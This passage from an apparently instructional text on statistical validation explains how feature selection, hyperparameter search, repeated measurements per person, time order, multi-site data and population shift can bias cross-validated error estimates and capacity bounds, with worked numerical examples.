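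The outer folds may lead to different settings, which is fine because the estimate describes the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, rather than any one setting. Even if the labels are coin flips, the search does not make the estimate too optimistic, because the outer cases played no part in the choice. The outer loop is ordinary five-fold cross-validation of a longer procedure, so the margin in its guarantee for the tested rules stays at 0.194 however many settings the analyst tries.

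The method costs 405 training runs here, before the final choice in step 5. It also protects only against choices made inside the loop. An analyst who runs nested cross-validation for ten procedures and reports the lowest result has moved the problem one level up. (The nested cross-validation that Bates and colleagues use for intervals has similar loops but a different purpose.)

### Selecting genes before making the folds

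Feature construction is probably the easiest place to make this mistake, because it often happens before the analyst thinks training has begun. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how serious the mistake can be. Several studies had by then reported classifiers that used only two or three genes and made almost no errors.

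They reanalysed two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They added genes to a linear discriminant one at a time and compared two ways of cross-validating. The internal version selected the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the classifier. The external version repeated the selection in every fold, using only the training samples.

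| Data | Internal leave-one-out, three genes | External ten-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15%, with more than seven genes |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |

These comparisons don't use the same number of folds or genes, so the gaps are not due to selection bias alone. In a second experiment, which removes most of the doubt, Ambroise and McLachlan randomly permuted the colon labels 20 times, so that no gene carried any information, and let a support vector machine discard the least useful genes step by step. The internal error averaged close to zero with 128 genes left and was still only about 10 per cent with eight. The external ten-fold error was between 40 and 45 per cent, which is reasonable for useless predictions when 40 of the 62 samples are tumours.

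With 2,000 genes, some will correlate with any set of labels by chance. If the genes were independent, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.44 with the permuted labels of 62 samples. That correlation is calculated using the sample that leave-one-out later holds out, so the classifier already uses information about that sample's label. When the analyst repeats the selection without the held-out sample, a gene that correlates with the other 61 labels by chance does not help predict the last one.

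External cross-validation also agreed well with a direct test, in which the researchers split the colon data in half 50 times, selected genes and trained on one half, and tested on the other. The average test error was above 15 per cent for every number of genes, and external ten-fold cross-validation on the training half estimated this error with little bias. Six of the colon samples may be mislabelled. The selection bias almost disappeared without them, but removing the hardest cases makes almost any classifier look better.

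A capacity bound also has to account for how the genes were selected. For three genes and 62 samples, Vapnik's later form gives a correction of 0.535 if the genes were fixed in advance. There are about 1.3 billion ways to choose three genes from 2,000, and adding the logarithm of that number raises the correction to 0.790. So even a classifier with no training errors would have no useful guarantee.

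### A few components can hide a thousand features

Partial least squares creates the same problem. In the schizophrenia study described earlier, d was set to the number of scores, or components, which ignored the fact that the labels were used to compute them. When they cross-validated, Górriz and colleagues repeated the feature extraction inside every fold to avoid overfitting, but their 2019 bound does not account for such overfitting.

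We can calculate what happens when the features are unrelated to the labels. Suppose there are 200 cases, each with 1,000 independent standard normal features and a label of +1 or −1 decided by a coin flip. The first component weights each feature by how strongly it varies with the labels, so the weight vector is the sum of each case's label times its features. Each training case therefore contributes about 1,000 to its own score, in the direction of its label, while the other 199 cases add noise with a standard deviation of √(199 × 1,000), or about 446.

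The score therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than 2.24 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the training error is about 0.012. For one feature and 200 cases, Vapnik's later form of the bound adds 0.235 to this. The result is R ≤ 0.25, supposedly with 95 per cent confidence, but R is 0.5, and the bound would fail in practically every sample.

The theorem does not apply here, because its proof requires the class of rules to stay the same when cases are swapped with those in the imagined second sample. Swapping a case changes the component, because the case's label helped determine the weights.

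One fix is to compute the components on separate data. The analyst could use 100 cases to find the component and the other 100 to fit a threshold on it, which gives a correction of 0.322. But it is usually better to train the whole classifier on the first 100 cases and test it on the other 100, because Hoeffding's margin for a fixed rule is only 0.122.

Another is to use features that don't depend on the labels, such as principal components, which capture the directions in which the measurements vary most. As with the eight brain-scan features earlier, the bound strictly applies to R only if the features come from other people's scans. Features from the same scans still allow a valid test of whether the labels are coin flips.

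The analyst can also apply the capacity bound to the whole pipeline, which here means every linear rule on the 1,000 features. As we saw, that bound is vacuous for 200 cases, so a useful bound needs some other limit on the reduction. Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Storcheus (2015), in *Generalization Bounds for Supervised Dimensionality Reduction*, use Rademacher complexity to analyse the reduction and the classifier together. Their penalty depends on the sum of the largest singular values of the operator that reduces the data. The analysis covers the use of labels in both steps, but only if that sum is limited.

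### Which mistakes raise the score most?

Roth's 2026 audit measured many such mistakes on the same 2,047 datasets, which typically had about 1,900 rows and 18 features. For each mistake, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation with and without it on the same folds and compared the areas under the ROC curve.

| Mistake | Average change in the area |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all rows | 0.000 |
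| Computing principal components from all rows | +0.001 |
| Selecting features using all rows, typical datasets | +0.001 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Deciding when to stop training by the test score | +0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by the test score | +0.013 |
| Replacing each category with its average label over all rows | +0.021 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations | +0.040 |
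| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling the data before dividing it into folds hardly mattered, though textbooks often warn against it, because scaling doesn't use the labels and one held-out row barely changes the average of 1,900 rows. Mistakes that use the labels did more damage. Feature selection was harmless in typical datasets but harmful in those with many features, which fits the results for gene data.

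The figure for ten configurations overstates the leakage, because the version without leakage picks a configuration at random. Picking the best of ten gives a better classifier as well as an inflated score. Roth attributes about 90 per cent of the gap at the typical dataset size to noise, assuming that the gain from choosing among random seeds measures the noise. But a related experiment still found a gap of +0.035 with 100,000 rows, where there is little noise. If configurations differ about as much in smaller datasets, most of the +0.040 is a real improvement.

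The seed figure is uncertain too. Another experiment in the audit found a gain from ten seeds of +0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which returns the same rule for every seed. The two figures for ten seeds are hard to reconcile, so the order of the last two rows means little.

Sample size mattered more than these differences, and the mistakes are most dangerous in small studies. In the related experiment, the gap from choosing configurations was +0.115 with 50 rows and +0.053 with 2,000. Copying rows of the rarer label before making the folds raised the area by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000, because copies of the same row can end up in both training and test data.

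### Several measurements of one person

Suppose the 200 cases are ten voice recordings from each of 20 people, half of whom have a disease. If an analyst assigns recordings to folds at random, a held-out recording almost always has other recordings of the same speaker in the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier can then match the held-out recording to one of these and assign it the same label. Its cross-validated error could be close to zero even if the disease has no effect on the voice and R for a new person is therefore 0.5.

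Grouped cross-validation puts all of a person's recordings in the same fold. With five folds, each rule is trained on recordings from 16 people and tested on recordings from the other four. This is the right test if the classifier will diagnose new people, but random folds may be closer to the intended use if it will only label new recordings of the same 20 people.

Grouping corrects the comparison, but the data still come from only 20 people. Each person's error rate is between 0 and 1, and these rates are independent between people, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 20. The margin for a rule fixed in advance is then 0.274, compared with 0.087 for 200 independent cases. Five grouped folds have only four people each, so the margin of their guarantee is 0.612.

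Capacity bounds also require independent cases. If the analyst keeps one recording per person, the bound is valid with n = 20, and the correction for two features is 0.766. Using n = 200 would reduce the correction to 0.286, but the bound's proof would not hold, because it relies on swapping cases independently of one another.

The audit's data provide little evidence on how much grouping matters. Roth could test it on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where random folds raised the area by 0.01 compared with folds that kept each advertisement together. Most public datasets no longer contain the identifiers needed for this test. Medical data with many recordings per patient could behave very differently.

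### Training on the future

Random folds also let a classifier train on cases that came after the ones it has to predict. Walk-forward validation avoids this by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. Its first classifiers are trained on few cases, so a plain comparison with random folds could not separate the effects of time and training size. Roth therefore compared walk-forward validation with a version that shuffled the rows but kept the same training sizes.

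On 14 datasets with real timestamps, the shuffled version scored 0.023 higher on average. The difference was −0.006 on 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no lasting pattern, and +0.002 on 23 datasets whose columns only looked like dates. So time order seems to matter when the relationship between features and labels changes over time.

The average of 0.023 is fragile, though. The shuffled version scored higher on only eight of the 14 datasets. The largest effect was for credit card fraud, at +0.12 on 20,000 rows, but it fell to +0.013 on all 284,000 rows. The experiment also could not detect features that contain later information, such as an average over the following week. Walk-forward validation doesn't remove that mistake, so the analyst has to check when each feature would have been available.

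### Data from several sites

Multi-site studies combine both problems, because cases from one hospital share a scanner, a staff and a way of recruiting patients. Suppose 80 per cent of the participants are patients at five hospitals, and 20 per cent are at five others. A classifier that only recognises the scanner can predict the more common label at each hospital. With random folds, its error is 0.20. At a new hospital with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, its error is 0.50 because it gives everyone the same label.

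Leave-site-out cross-validation holds out one hospital at a time. The scanner classifier then gives everyone in the held-out hospital the same label, which is wrong for either 20 or 80 per cent of them, so its poor results reveal the problem. As with people, the number of sites limits the precision of the estimate. Ten thousand scans from ten hospitals still provide only ten tests of how well the classifier transfers to a new hospital.

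These folds estimate performance at a new site only if that site resembles the ones in the study, as if all were drawn from the same population of sites. Results from five university hospitals, for example, may poorly predict performance at a rural clinic. Gorriz leaves this kind of validation for future work on bounds for brain scans.

### A change of population

Capacity bounds and cross-validation apply only to new cases from the same population as the original data, and having more cases or a smaller delta doesn't change that. Gorriz suggests that a bound for a different population would need an extra term for the difference between the two populations, but doesn't give a way to calculate it.

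That term can be large even when most cases stay the same. Suppose R is 0.20 in the old population, and 10 per cent of the new cases come from a group the study did not include. The classifier might mislabel all of these cases, so its error could be as high as 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.28. The relationship between features and labels can also change within the old groups, for example when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, which could raise the error further.

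Unlabelled cases from the new population can show that the features have changed, but not whether the labels still depend on them in the same way. Measuring the new error requires a labelled sample from that population. If the trained rule makes 8 errors on 40 such cases, the exact binomial bound again gives R ≤ 0.332 with 95 per cent confidence, where R is now the error on the new population.
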